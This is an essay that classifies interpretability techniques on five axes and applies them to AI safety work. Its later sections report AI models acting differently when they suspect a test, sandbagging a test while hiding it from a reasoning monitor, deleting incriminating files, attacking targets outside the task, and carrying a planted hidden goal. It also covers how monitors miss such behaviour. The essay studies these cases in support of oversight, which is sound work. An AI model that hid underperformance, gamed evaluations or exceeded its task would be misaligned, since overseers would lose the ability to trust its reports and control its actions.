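Developers who want a check that makes different mistakes from their training methods have to compare techniques on more than timing. A comparison on all five axes starts with a sentence that names both the technique and its use, such as "a linear probe on layer 20 that blocks harmful requests". Five questions follow:

1. Would the user count it as success to learn something about the model, or to get different behaviour from it?
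2. What did people tell the technique about what to find, including any choices they made afterwards?
3. Which inputs and which parts of the model does the result describe, and which inputs did the technique learn from?
4. What exactly is the claim, and what is the strongest evidence for it?
5. When do researchers build the technique, and when does someone use it?

The question about evidence comes fourth because what needs evidence depends on the purpose and the scope. If an answer differs between uses, the right entry is "depends on use".

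The table applies these questions to ten techniques but doesn't limit any of them to one use. Its confidence column lists the kind of evidence each technique normally produces, because judging a particular result would require the details of the experiment.

| Technique | Purpose | Supervision | Scope | Confidence rests on | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Explain | Choice of how to alter the input | One prediction | Fit to the altered copies | After an output |
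| Integrated gradients | Explain | Choice of a baseline | One prediction | Scores that add up exactly | After an output |
| Linear probe | Depends on use | Labels for every example | Depends on use | Depends on use | Depends on use |
| Sparse autoencoder | Depends on use | None in training, names afterwards | One layer, on text like the training sample | Reconstruction and tests of feature names | After training |
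| Activation patching | Explain | Paired prompts | The prompts and components tested | An intervention | After training |
| Steering vector | Depends on use | Two contrasting sets of texts | Every steered input, but unevenly | An intervention | Depends on use |
| Attribution graph | Explain | None for the features, names afterwards | One prompt | Follow-up interventions | After an output |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Explain | A task for each circuit | One task per circuit | Interventions on the circuit | Built in training, interpreted afterwards |
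| Concept layer | Depends on use | Concept labels for the training data | The last step of every output | Exact contributions to each score | Built in training, read at each output |
| Natural language autoencoder | Explain | Descriptions by a language model | One activation at a time | Reconstruction from the description | After training |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. For example, an SAE's supervision entry would change if someone used labels to choose its features.

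"An intervention" also covers more than one kind of evidence. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) distinguishes two directions of activation patching. Researchers can copy an activation from a clean run, where the model shows the behaviour, into a corrupted run, where it doesn't. If the behaviour returns, the activation is sufficient for it. They can also copy an activation from the corrupted run into the clean one. If the behaviour disappears, the original activation was necessary.

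In the earlier example, either of two attention heads, A and B, is enough for the right answer. Copying A's clean activation into the corrupted run restores the answer, but copying its corrupted activation into the clean run changes nothing, because B still works. If the model needs both heads, the first experiment changes nothing and the second breaks the answer. A researcher who ran only one of these experiments might call A crucial or irrelevant, depending on which one, and the table would have the same entry for both conclusions.

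The concept layer has its own row because Steerling-8B as a whole would need several. Madsen and colleagues explain each passage of the model's output in three ways. They score the prompt tokens with integrated gradients, use the concept layer to rank the concepts that contributed most, and retrieve the training passages with the most similar representations. They also control the model by changing its concept activations while it runs.

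"Depends on use" appears eight times in the table, four times under purpose and never under supervision. How a technique works mostly determines what people have to supply, while the user decides its purpose.

### One probe, three uses

A researcher could use the same linear probe, trained to distinguish true statements from false ones, to support a research finding, monitor a deployed chatbot or provide a signal for training another model.

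| | Research finding | Deployment monitor | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Explain how the model represents truth | Control which replies reach users | Control what another model learns |
| Supervision | Labelled statements | Labelled statements | Labelled statements |
| Scope | Statements like those in the dataset | Every reply, including unusual ones | Whatever the new model writes as it changes |
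| Confidence | Does the model use this direction? | How many alarms are right? | Does a high score still mean a true claim? |
| Timing | After training | At each reply | During the other model's training |

High accuracy isn't enough to support the research finding. The researcher would also want to know whether a classifier that sees only the words does as well, and whether changing the activation along the probe's direction changes what the model treats as true. She can report AUROC, which covers all thresholds, but an operator who uses the probe as a monitor has to choose one. The best choice depends on how common false replies are and how bad it is to block a true one.

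The same classifier has to meet a higher standard when it is used as a training signal, as probes are in *Features as Rewards*, because it must stay accurate as training changes what the model writes. Suppose a model writes 1,000 false claims before training, and the probe rates 50 of them as true, an error rate of 5%. If training then rewards the model for high probe scores, the model may learn to write mostly false claims of the kind that fooled the probe. The error rate on those claims could be close to 100%, while a test set drawn from the original claims would still show about 5%.

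Every entry except supervision changes with the use. Supervision is also less simple in the last case, because the human labels guide the second model indirectly, through the probe's scores. An objection such as "probes only show correlations" is serious for a research finding that rests on accuracy alone, but it matters much less for a monitor that works.

The five axes therefore classify uses better than they classify methods. The rows for LIME and integrated gradients contain no "depends on use", largely because people use them for one thing. Even for these methods, the evidence needed can vary. A developer debugging a loan model can treat a LIME explanation as a clue and test it, whereas an applicant who was refused a loan may have no other evidence.

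### Whether the axes are independent

Calling the axes independent could mean that every combination of answers is possible, or that the answer on one axis gives no clue to the others. The axes clearly aren't independent in the second, stricter sense. For example, a technique that explains a single prediction probably needs few labels and is used after training.

Of the five axes, confidence depends most on the others. Scope matters because researchers can test a claim about one prompt by rerunning that prompt with changes, but they can't do this for every input a chatbot might receive. Purpose matters too, because a change in the model's answers is enough to support a claim about control but not a claim about how the model represents something.

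The image recognition scheme in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) has a similar problem. Wan, Gao and colleagues classify methods by intent, object, presentation and methodology, but concede that the first three largely determine the methodology and that the values within a dimension mostly don't exclude one another. Their "intent" dimension describes timing rather than purpose, because it separates methods that analyse a finished model from methods that build interpretability in.

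Related axes can still be worth having, because an axis is redundant only if its entry follows from the others. Supervision, confidence and timing don't seem redundant. An ordinary probe and contrast-consistent search can have the same aim and cover the same statements but need different amounts of labelling. Two teams can make the same claim about the same probe even if only one has tested the claim with an intervention. A researcher can run integrated gradients on a training checkpoint or on the finished model. Purpose and scope are harder to isolate, because changing either usually changes what counts as good evidence.

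### Empty combinations

If each axis had only two values, there would be 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and some would contain no techniques. Søgaard considers finding such gaps one of the main reasons to build a taxonomy. When no method in a class has some property, researchers can ask whether such a method is impossible or whether they could design one.

Some combinations are impossible. Nobody can explain a particular output before training, because the model hasn't produced any outputs yet. Control without any supervision is nearly impossible. An SAE can find directions without labels, but an operator who wants to steer with one must choose which to amplify, and that choice counts as supervision because it specifies the target. If supervision includes only the information used to train the SAE, unsupervised control is common.

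Other combinations are rare because they take too many resources. Researchers have proved bounds on the accuracy of very small transformers, but not of large language models. A useful proof about a large model is logically possible, but researchers don't know whether the obstacle is the lack of a good method or something more fundamental about such networks.

A combination can look empty because the best-known example belongs to a different combination. Concept bottlenecks need a label for every concept, but built-in interpretability doesn't always require labels, since weight-sparse transformers have no list of concepts. Gao and colleagues' survey of built-in methods for language models describes five design principles, including aligning the model with known concepts, dividing it into explicit modules, and encouraging sparsity.

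Some methods fall between "during training" and "after training". *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) describes semantic bottleneck networks, which start from a trained network. Researchers add a layer in which each dimension stands for one concept, train the connections into it, and then train a new final part of the network on top. The early layers were originally trained without the concepts, but the finished model has to use the concepts.

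Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, distinguish explanations by source and depth to match them to the needs of an application. Source is whether an explanation comes from the process that made the decision or is a rationalisation after the fact. Depth is whether it describes only how the system used its current input or also covers the experience that shaped the system. An after-the-fact rationalisation can cover past experience, although the combination may seem contradictory. For example, a service robot that took the long way around a building could answer, "Because Fred told me to go that way last week." A separate program could produce that answer from the robot's records without access to its decision process, and nothing guarantees that the answer is true.

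### Why taxonomies disagree

Søgaard examined ten taxonomies of interpretability methods, published from 2018 onwards, and found each one redundant, incomplete or inconsistent. One was redundant because it separated built-in methods from post hoc ones and then made the same distinction again under the names "in-model" and "post-model". Another divided explanations into those based on attention, those that discover rules and those that summarise. It was incomplete because it left out methods that interpret a network through its gates, which regulate how much information passes through. It was also inconsistent because it defined one class by the part of the model and the other two by the form of the explanation. For example, removing attention heads to see which ones matter fits both the attention and summarising classes.

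Six methods appeared in more than one of these taxonomies, and the taxonomies classified four of them differently. The sample is small, but a later review, Speith's *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (2022), found similar disagreements. It compared eleven papers and found four ways of building a taxonomy: sorting methods by how they work, by what they produce, by separate conceptual dimensions such as local versus global, or by a mix of these.

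LIME appears in Speith's comparison as a surrogate model, as explanation by simplification and as a measure of feature importance. The first two labels mean the same thing, and the third is compatible because LIME builds a simple model whose coefficients measure importance. Counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to change to get a different output, count as "local" in one paper and "example-based" in another. Both labels are correct, since "local" describes the scope of the explanation and "example-based" describes its form.

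Two taxonomies disagree about both integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a related attribution method. One classifies integrated gradients as a gradient method and DeepLIFT as a perturbation method. The other classifies integrated gradients as a perturbation method and DeepLIFT as one that exploits the network's structure. Either label describes part of integrated gradients, because the method averages gradients but computes them at altered inputs between the baseline and the real input.

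Much of the disagreement therefore arises because taxonomies classify methods by different criteria. The mixed taxonomies are still flawed, because they combine several criteria in one list. Speith warns that a list containing both "visual explanation" and "local explanation" suggests that a method must be one or the other, though a heat map for a single image is both.

Separate axes avoid this fault, but the five used here would not fully satisfy Søgaard, because several entries in the table contain two answers and the axes leave out important properties. His own scheme distinguishes only local from global methods and forward from backward ones. Backward methods send a signal through the network in reverse, as gradient methods do. Because the rules depend only on the operations a method performs, Søgaard can derive general results. For example, no method in one of his four classes can be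 mathematically equivalent to a method in another, so anyone searching for duplicates need only compare methods within a class.

The five axes can't support results like that, because the same method can be classified differently in different projects. Søgaard's scheme, by contrast, classifies the truth probe the same way in all three of its uses. But even strict definitions are hard to apply consistently. Søgaard argues that methods that explain predictions through training examples are necessarily local and challenges readers to name a global one, yet his own list of global methods includes TracIn, which explains them this way.

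Speith proposes three remedies. The first is a combined taxonomy with separate dimensions for how a method works, what it produces and how it presents the result. A method can have several values in one dimension. The second is a searchable database of methods. The third is a decision tree that uses a series of questions to lead users to a suitable method. The same method can appear at several points in the tree because it may suit several purposes. Of the three remedies, the decision tree comes closest to classifying uses.

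Schwalbe and Finzel took the most thorough approach. They reviewed over 70 surveys, merged their terms into one taxonomy and used it to classify more than 50 methods. The taxonomy follows the steps of building an explanation system: defining the problem, choosing the properties of the explaining component, and choosing how to evaluate it. Evaluation is a separate branch, which keeps a method's properties apart from its performance in a particular test more cleanly than a confidence axis alongside four others. However, they deliberately leave the analysis of particular use cases to other work, and the truth probe shows how much that can leave undecided.

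### Other ways to divide the field

Bereska and Gavves divide interpretability into four approaches, ordered roughly from the outside of the model to the inside. Behavioural methods, such as LIME, study inputs and outputs. Attributional methods, such as integrated gradients, use gradients to measure each input's influence. Concept-based methods look for high-level ideas in the model's representations, usually with probes, and may then manipulate them. Mechanistic methods start from neurons, features and connections and try to find the computation that links them.

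This is easier to remember than five axes, and a newcomer can quickly see which methods belong together. But each label combines several properties. "Mechanistic" implies access to the internals, causal evidence and an ambition to explain a lot of the model, and a project might have only one or two of these. Bereska and Gavves list probes and SAEs among the tools of mechanistic research, but note that these methods are only observational. Their survey also draws distinctions much like some of the five axes, such as whether a method is global or local, and whether it is applied before, during or after training.

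Sharkey and colleagues divide mechanistic interpretability more simply, into reverse engineering, which starts from components (as with SAEs), and concept-based work, which starts from concepts (as with probes). This division is close to the supervision axis. In their account, reverse engineering has three steps: breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. An SAE does only the first, a language model that names the SAE's features does the second, and activation patching can do the third. This exposes a weakness in the table of ten techniques, which compares single steps with whole procedures, such as finding and testing a circuit in a weight-sparse transformer. A low confidence entry for an SAE alone is a poor guide to a study that follows the SAE with patching.

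Besides source and depth, Sheh and Monteath's scheme includes scope, which separates explanations that justify a particular decision from those that teach someone about the system more generally. They place decision trees in all eight combinations of the three dimensions. Their approach is also about uses, because they start from what an application needs. Their terms are easy to confuse, and in one passage they swap the names of depth and scope.

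The five axes don't capture depth, which is how far back an explanation traces the cause of an output. If a military system mistakes a turtle for a weapon, a saliency map can show which parts of the image the system relied on. The people in charge would also want to know what in the training data caused the mistake, because the answer may suggest where else the system will make it. Both explanations could be local and have the same timing. Steerling-8B's retrieval of similar training passages is meant to trace outputs back to training data, although similarity alone doesn't prove that a passage caused an output.

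Some schemes are useful for narrower purposes. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) sorts methods by the type of transformer they suit: encoder-only models, which represent a text as a whole; decoder-only models, which generate one token at a time; and models that combine the two. This helps someone find a method that runs on a particular model. But most chatbots are decoder-only, so the scheme doesn't distinguish between the methods a researcher could use to study one.

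### What the five axes leave out

The five axes leave out the form of the output, which may be a number, a picture, a set of rules or a paragraph of text. Søgaard omits form from his taxonomy because it doesn't belong to the method. LIME's results, for example, can appear as coefficients, rules or a visualisation. That is a good reason to omit it when classifying methods, but form matters when classifying uses. As Speith points out, text takes time to read, which makes it less suitable when someone has to decide quickly.

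The axes also don't record who the explanation is for. Speith describes earlier work that linked types of explanation to the people who need them. Someone affected by a decision may want that decision explained, a regulator may care more about discrimination across all decisions, and a developer may want to examine the internals. *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* gives the audience a larger role. Its cognitive dimension covers fitting explanations to the user's picture of the system, and its functional dimension covers practical work such as debugging.

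The audience can change whether an explanation has to be true. Sheh and Monteath suggest that a plausible, easily accepted explanation may serve someone puzzled by a service robot better than the true one, but accident investigators need the true one. The two explanations might be classified identically on purpose, supervision, scope and timing, so a procedure that leaves out the audience could lead to the wrong standard of evidence.

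The computing resources a technique needs also depend on the size of the model. A model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in each activation, stored at 2 bytes per number, produces about 1.3 megabytes of activations per token. Storing them for a conversation of 10,000 tokens takes about 13 gigabytes. Large models also run across several processors, with each layer's weights split between them, and a lot of interpretability software is written for a single processor. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a system that reads every layer and applies steering vectors in models split this way, with up to 70 billion parameters.

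The same paper overstates the difficulty when it says that such work on large models had been effectively impossible, since Bereska and Gavves had already cited circuit research on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. But that research required resources that many groups lack, so whether a technique is practical depends on who is using it.

The five axes leave out access to the model's internals, which is their most serious omission. Schwalbe and Finzel add a class between the usual two, model-agnostic and model-specific methods. Their example is a method that extracts rules from the outputs of successive layers without using the rest of the architecture.

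Speith's review gives a reason not to add an axis for every omission. One earlier proposal had more than 30 dimensions, which Speith thinks is too many to give an overview. Adding form, audience, cost and access to the original five axes would raise the number of combinations from 32 to 512, even if each axis had only two values. Access is the strongest candidate of the four, because it can determine the choice of technique before any other axis is considered. Of the ten techniques in the first table, only LIME is available to someone who can send a model inputs and see its outputs but can't access its internals.

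## What the classification tells someone doing safety work

Developers can read and change every activation in their own models, so they have to choose a technique by the task rather than by what they can access. Four tasks come up often in safety work: searching a model for unknown flaws before release, monitoring it for a known risk after release, changing an unwanted behaviour, and supplying evidence for a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step.

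### What each task requires

| | Unknown flaws | Known risk in use | Unwanted behaviour | Safety case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Explain | Control which outputs get through | Control | Explain, to justify a claim |
| Supervision | As little as possible about the flaw | Labelled examples of the risk | Examples with and without the behaviour | Depends on the claim |
| Scope | Many kinds of input | Every output, including unusual ones | Wherever the behaviour occurs, plus side effects elsewhere | Every use that the case covers |
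| Confidence | Enough to justify a follow-up | Error rates on realistic traffic | A measured change in behaviour | At least interventions and tests with known answers |
| Timing | Checkpoints and the finished model | At each output | In training or at each output | Before release, and again after further training |
| Candidates | SAEs, natural language autoencoders, open questions to an activation oracle | Linear probes | Prompting, fine-tuning, steering | None alone |

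The standards of evidence differ because mistakes have different consequences. Suppose an audit tool suggests 50 possible flaws, each takes an hour to check, and two turn out to be real. After a little over a week of work, the team has found two flaws it didn't know about, which is a good result. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) can therefore be useful in an audit even though many of its descriptions are false. But a monitor that blocked replies automatically would be unusable if it was wrong 48 times out of 50.

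A search also needs a technique that can find concepts nobody supplied, which rules out ordinary probes, even accurate ones. But a team monitoring a known risk can collect examples of it, and probes have generally done better than SAE features on known concepts.

A team can change a behaviour without understanding it, but it has to check whether the change damaged other behaviours. A vector that stops a model flattering users might also make it rude or worse at arithmetic, and a test of flattery wouldn't reveal this.

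The safety case is the hardest of the four. No interpretability technique can support the claim that a model will never deceive its operators, because that claim covers inputs nobody has tried. Developers can still use evidence from inside the model to support narrower claims. For example, they usually argue that a model is safe partly because it behaved well in tests. This argument is much weaker if the model behaved well only because it recognised the tests, and internal evidence can help settle whether it did.

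### A blind audit for a planted objective

Marks and colleagues ran a practice version of the search task in 2025. They fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers, who didn't know the goal, tried to uncover it. Google DeepMind uses the exercise as an example of a proxy task that measures understanding directly, since those researchers could succeed only by finding out what was going on inside the model.

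The audit matches the first column of the table fairly well. Its purpose is to explain, because the auditors succeed by stating the goal correctly and don't have to change the model's behaviour. They have no labelled examples of the goal, but they know there is something to find, which the auditor of a real model doesn't. The scope has to be wide at first, since a hidden goal could affect behaviour in any context, although one good lead may be enough. The audit takes place after training. The evidence is strong because the organisers planted the goal and can check the auditors' answer against it.

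The exercise, though, tests a team together with all its tools. If a team finds the goal after noticing an SAE feature, this shows that the SAE helped only if similar teams without one fail or take longer. Google DeepMind counts extracting a hidden goal among the successes of SAEs, although SAEs were unreliable in the similar audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. An organiser would also need to include some models without a hidden goal, to measure how often auditors report one that isn't there. That error matters a great deal when a company is deciding whether to delay a release.

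### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's 2025 work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 dealt with a flaw in alignment tests. Many of these tests put a model in a staged situation where it could do something harmful, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often remarked that the situation looked like a test, and models that make this remark rarely go on to misbehave. A developer could throw out the runs that contain such remarks and score the rest, but the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* points out that this works only if the model always mentions its suspicion.

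The researchers first trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot from post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. They then compared how active each feature was in an early snapshot and in the final model. On the staged scenarios, a feature for fake or suspicious content increased the most. Features for fictional content, machine-generated text and writing about AI safety also increased sharply on one or more of the tests. For the main set of scenarios, the researchers measured activations only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks couldn't have caused the increase.

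Nobody trained the SAE to find awareness of tests specifically, but people had to recognise it in lists of fast-rising features that also included colons in structured data and fragments of words. The researchers also replaced the automatic labels of the four interesting features with their own.

Another method needed only the models' output scores. Logit diff amplification exaggerates whatever training has changed:

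$$\text{logit}_{\text{amplified}} = \text{logit}_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(\text{logit}_{\text{new}} - \text{logit}_{\text{old}})$$

If a word has a score of 2 in the old model and 3 in the new one, setting α to 1 gives it a score of 4. The amplified model mentioned tests more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, and often earlier in its answer. This suggests the new model is inclined to mention tests even in some cases where it doesn't do so.

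To find out whether the awareness affected behaviour, the researchers collected 14 vectors that might represent it. Ten were SAE features: the four from the search and six that they found in other ways, including one for living in a simulation or dream. The other four came from pairs of short contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario." and "The following is a real scenario." The researchers steered the model against one vector at a time, at every token. Three sets of tests gave these results:

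| Test | Unsteered runs that mentioned a test | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions with a vector suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged scenarios (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0 to 9%, depending on the vector |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Google DeepMind summarises the case as a rise from 0% to roughly 8%. That matches the most effective vectors on the first test, which reached at most 8 to 9%, but most vectors gave 1 to 5% or had no effect on misaligned actions. Google DeepMind also reports that the best vector came from a single contrasting pair of prompts, and that SAEs did no better than this much simpler method.

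The older model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved on about 11% of the staged scenarios, so suppressing awareness of the test could undo most of the apparent improvement there. On research sabotage, the older model misbehaved more than 40% of the time, and suppression raised the newer model's rate by only a few percentage points. The samples are small, and even if the true rate were 3%, 100 prompts would produce no misbehaviour about 5% of the time. The gap between 9% and 11% is only two prompts, so it only weakly supports Anthropic's observation that the steered model still behaved no worse than its predecessor.

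Steering might also have produced the misbehaviour by damaging the model. As a check, the researchers suppressed ten random SAE features with vectors of the same length as the other SAE vectors. Mentions of testing fell by less, and there were no misaligned actions. This is good evidence that steering with the SAE vectors didn't cause general damage. It is less conclusive for the vectors from contrasting pairs, because the researchers didn't set those to the same length, and a longer vector could do more damage.

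Other explanations are possible. A vector might mix awareness of tests with something about ethics, in which case suppressing it would weaken both. Anthropic considers this unlikely, because the contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour, but can't rule it out. In one steered run, the model deleted incriminating files without any of the written reasoning that usually comes before such an act. Perhaps it no longer suspected a test, or was reasoning less well. The unsteered model might also have done so well because the staged scenarios closely resembled ones Anthropic had used in training.

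The researchers also looked for the same link without steering. They took 1,000 answers from the earlier snapshot and excluded those that mentioned a test. In the remaining answers, the four features' activations predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. Awareness therefore seems to explain a small part of the ordinary variation in the model's behaviour.

Another experiment used 50 longer conversations in which another AI model played the auditor. In one, Claude managed mines in the Democratic Republic of Congo whose toxic runoff reached nearby villages. Without steering, it recognised the scenario as a test and refused to take part. When the feature for fake or suspicious content was suppressed, it kept maximising production after a local clinic reported 47 cases of acute poisoning. Steering with either that feature or one of the contrasting pairs increased several kinds of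 worrying behaviour, so the SAE was more useful here than Google DeepMind's verdict suggests. The steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions and leading situations, and it did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

Google DeepMind describes the unsteered model as deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass the test. Anthropic found no evidence of intent to deceive, and suspects that recognising a test simply reminds the model of its principles. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, since the behaviour would change in the same way under either. Both imply that test results overstate how well the model will behave in use.

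### A control technique that improves a measurement

Anthropic used steering to better estimate how the ordinary model would behave when it didn't suspect a test, and never meant to release the steered model. On the purpose axis, the aim was therefore to learn about the model, though the case is easy to misclassify because steering is a control technique.

This raises the standard of evidence. Besides a change in behaviour, Anthropic needed evidence that the behaviour changed because the model no longer took the situation for a test. This is why the random features matter so much. Google DeepMind calls establishing the cause a core difficulty for all such work.

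Supervision was light but came in at several points, from wording the contrasting prompts to choosing four features from a long list. The scope was a few sets of staged scenarios, and Anthropic notes that its alignment tests included no conversations in other languages. The evidence included interventions with a random control. As for timing, the researchers worked before release, on two versions of the model. The earlier version was more sensitive to suppression and sometimes misbehaved more than Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that later training also improved the model in ways that don't depend on recognising tests.

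In deciding on the release, Anthropic considered the internal evidence together with its other assessments, and judged that the model was very likely one of the most trustworthy yet released. The steering results made some behavioural scores less reassuring, but the comparison with older models limited how worrying they could be. Anthropic recommended that audits of a model's internals become a standard part of safety testing before release.

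### Internal evidence in later releases

Anthropic continued this kind of work in its November 2025 assessment of Claude Opus 4.5, in which it again tried to suppress the model's awareness of tests. It also used SAE features to follow up cases in which the model had left out worrying information. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tried activation oracles, attribution graphs and SAE features as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour. Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appeared to largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic had seen only modest effects on behaviour but considered the trend worth watching closely.

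Internal evidence helped to interpret misbehaviour that testers had already seen in Claude Mythos 5. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that it was aware at the time that the actions were transgressive. This could affect the remedy, because clearer instructions may be enough for a model that doesn't know an action is forbidden, but probably not for one that knows and acts anyway, which probably needs different training.

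Anthropic changed its formal view of alignment risk because of model behaviour. In its assessment of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, it raised the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

Outside readers have questioned how much confidence such assessments justify. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision to release that model but thought Anthropic's process for deciding on releases was breaking down. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that some of the verdicts on that later model are too confident, though it doesn't claim the model is unsafe. It raises three concerns: monitors that read a model's written reasoning miss whatever the model doesn't write down, the assessment underestimates the model's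 awareness of being tested, and most of the evaluators are models from the same family, so they may agree because they share assumptions. The last concern also applies to interpretability, since language models label SAE features and helped to train Anthropic's NLAs.

OpenAI uses internal evidence mainly for monitoring. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), classifiers read the model's activations while it writes, in settings with a higher risk of misuse. If the activations suggest that the model is about to produce harmful content, the system pauses the reply and a separate check determines whether to block it. OpenAI trains and tunes these classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

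This design suits a probe-like tool because a false alarm usually causes the user only a short delay. But the separate check can also clear harmful replies that the classifier caught. Suppose the activation classifier catches 98% of harmful replies and the check confirms 95% of those. The system then blocks 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%, of harmful replies. Nor can the check catch replies the classifier missed. In the two-stage system that covers all conversations, OpenAI reduces such misses by letting any one of several classifiers trigger the second stage.

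OpenAI's monitor for misalignment, by contrast, looks for harmful actions that the user never asked for, and it reads the model's written reasoning, its actions and the conversation rather than its activations. OpenAI is still investigating activation monitoring for this purpose. The supervision axis suggests one reason this is harder than detecting misuse. People try to misuse chatbots every day, so examples are plentiful. OpenAI's most severe category of misalignment covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, and its monitor has assigned that category only by mistake or in artificial tests, so a probe for such plans would have to learn from staged examples.

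Monitors that read text have become less dependable. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the written reasoning caught it less than 11% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Such monitors also have less to read when a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimated that without writing any reasoning, Astra can solve maths problems that take a person up to about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

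OpenAI nevertheless based its decision to release Astra on behaviour and safeguards. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) cites tests in which the model respected restrictions, better refusals of harmful requests, and monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions. The activation classifiers, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.6, protect against misuse and aren't evidence that Astra itself is aligned.

One of the behavioural results would benefit from a test like Anthropic's. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and counted serious misaligned actions. GPT-5.6 Sol had 73 and Astra had 34, a fall of 53%. But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for the older model. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model had shown such awareness, the fall was about 57%. This is reassuring only if Astra usually writes down its suspicion.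 Anthropic had warned about discounting runs this way, and Astra needs less written reasoning than earlier models did. OpenAI treats a different check as more informative. It gave a judge model pairs of real and replayed transcripts and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. In simulated cybersecurity exercises by AISI, Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The model often considered that the environment might be simulated, but AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected its actions. If Astra attacks only when it believes nothing is real, the test overstates the danger. Suppressing that belief might then reduce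 attacks, the reverse of what happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Where the labels mislead or fall silent

A team could follow the table of tasks and still choose badly, because the confidence axis records the kind of evidence but not the size of the effect. The ten SAE features in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 experiment all came from unsupervised training, and the researchers used them for the same purpose, at the same time, on the same prompts and with the same kind of control, so they have the same profile on all five axes. But only some of them produced misaligned actions when suppressed.

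The axes also leave out whether a simpler method would work as well. That can't be a fixed property of a technique, because it depends on the available alternatives. When OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a planted target, a monitor that read the model's reasoning and actions caught every successful attack, so a probe could add nothing except perhaps speed or lower cost. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on coding tasks and avoid detection, the first layer of OpenAI's production monitor caught 2.1% of cases. That leaves plenty of room for a probe to improve on it, though the probe would be classified the same way in both situations.

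The most serious omission concerns models that behave differently when tested. Most labelled examples of deception come from staged situations, so a probe may learn to detect the staging instead. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 1 when a model is deceiving someone, and the second is 1 when it recognises a test. A researcher collects deceptive answers from staged tests, (1, 1), and honest answers from everyday use, (0, 0). The difference of means is (1, 1), so the probe adds the two coordinates, and the threshold halfway between the two groups' scores is 1. This probe classifies all of the researcher's data correctly. But deception in everyday use, (1, 0), and an honest answer in a test, (0, 1), both score 1, so the probe can't distinguish them.

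Comparing deceptive answers with honest answers from the same staged tests would fix this example, since (1, 1) minus (0, 1) is (1, 0), which represents deception alone. This doesn't help if the model deceives people only when it believes nobody is testing it, because the staged tests then contain no deception. Researchers could first steer the model to suppress its awareness of tests and then collect examples, but they would have to check that the steering hadn't changed how the model represents deception. Claude Sonnet 5 apparently distinguishes tests from real use internally, so the problem may not be hypothetical.

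The classification can be useful even if it only narrows the choice of technique. Doctors can't tell which antibiotic will cure a particular infection just from knowing that a drug is an antibiotic, but they can rule out using one to treat a virus. Similarly, the supervision axis rules out a probe for finding a flaw that nobody has thought of, and the scope axis rules out treating an attribution graph for one prompt as evidence about every conversation. This seems sufficient as long as a team uses the profile as a filter and then runs a comparison. Google DeepMind recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing and reading the model's reasoning, and developing new ones only when those have failed. A team worried about deliberate underperformance would therefore test a probe and a text monitor on the same staged cases, with honest failures from the same tests as the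 comparison group.
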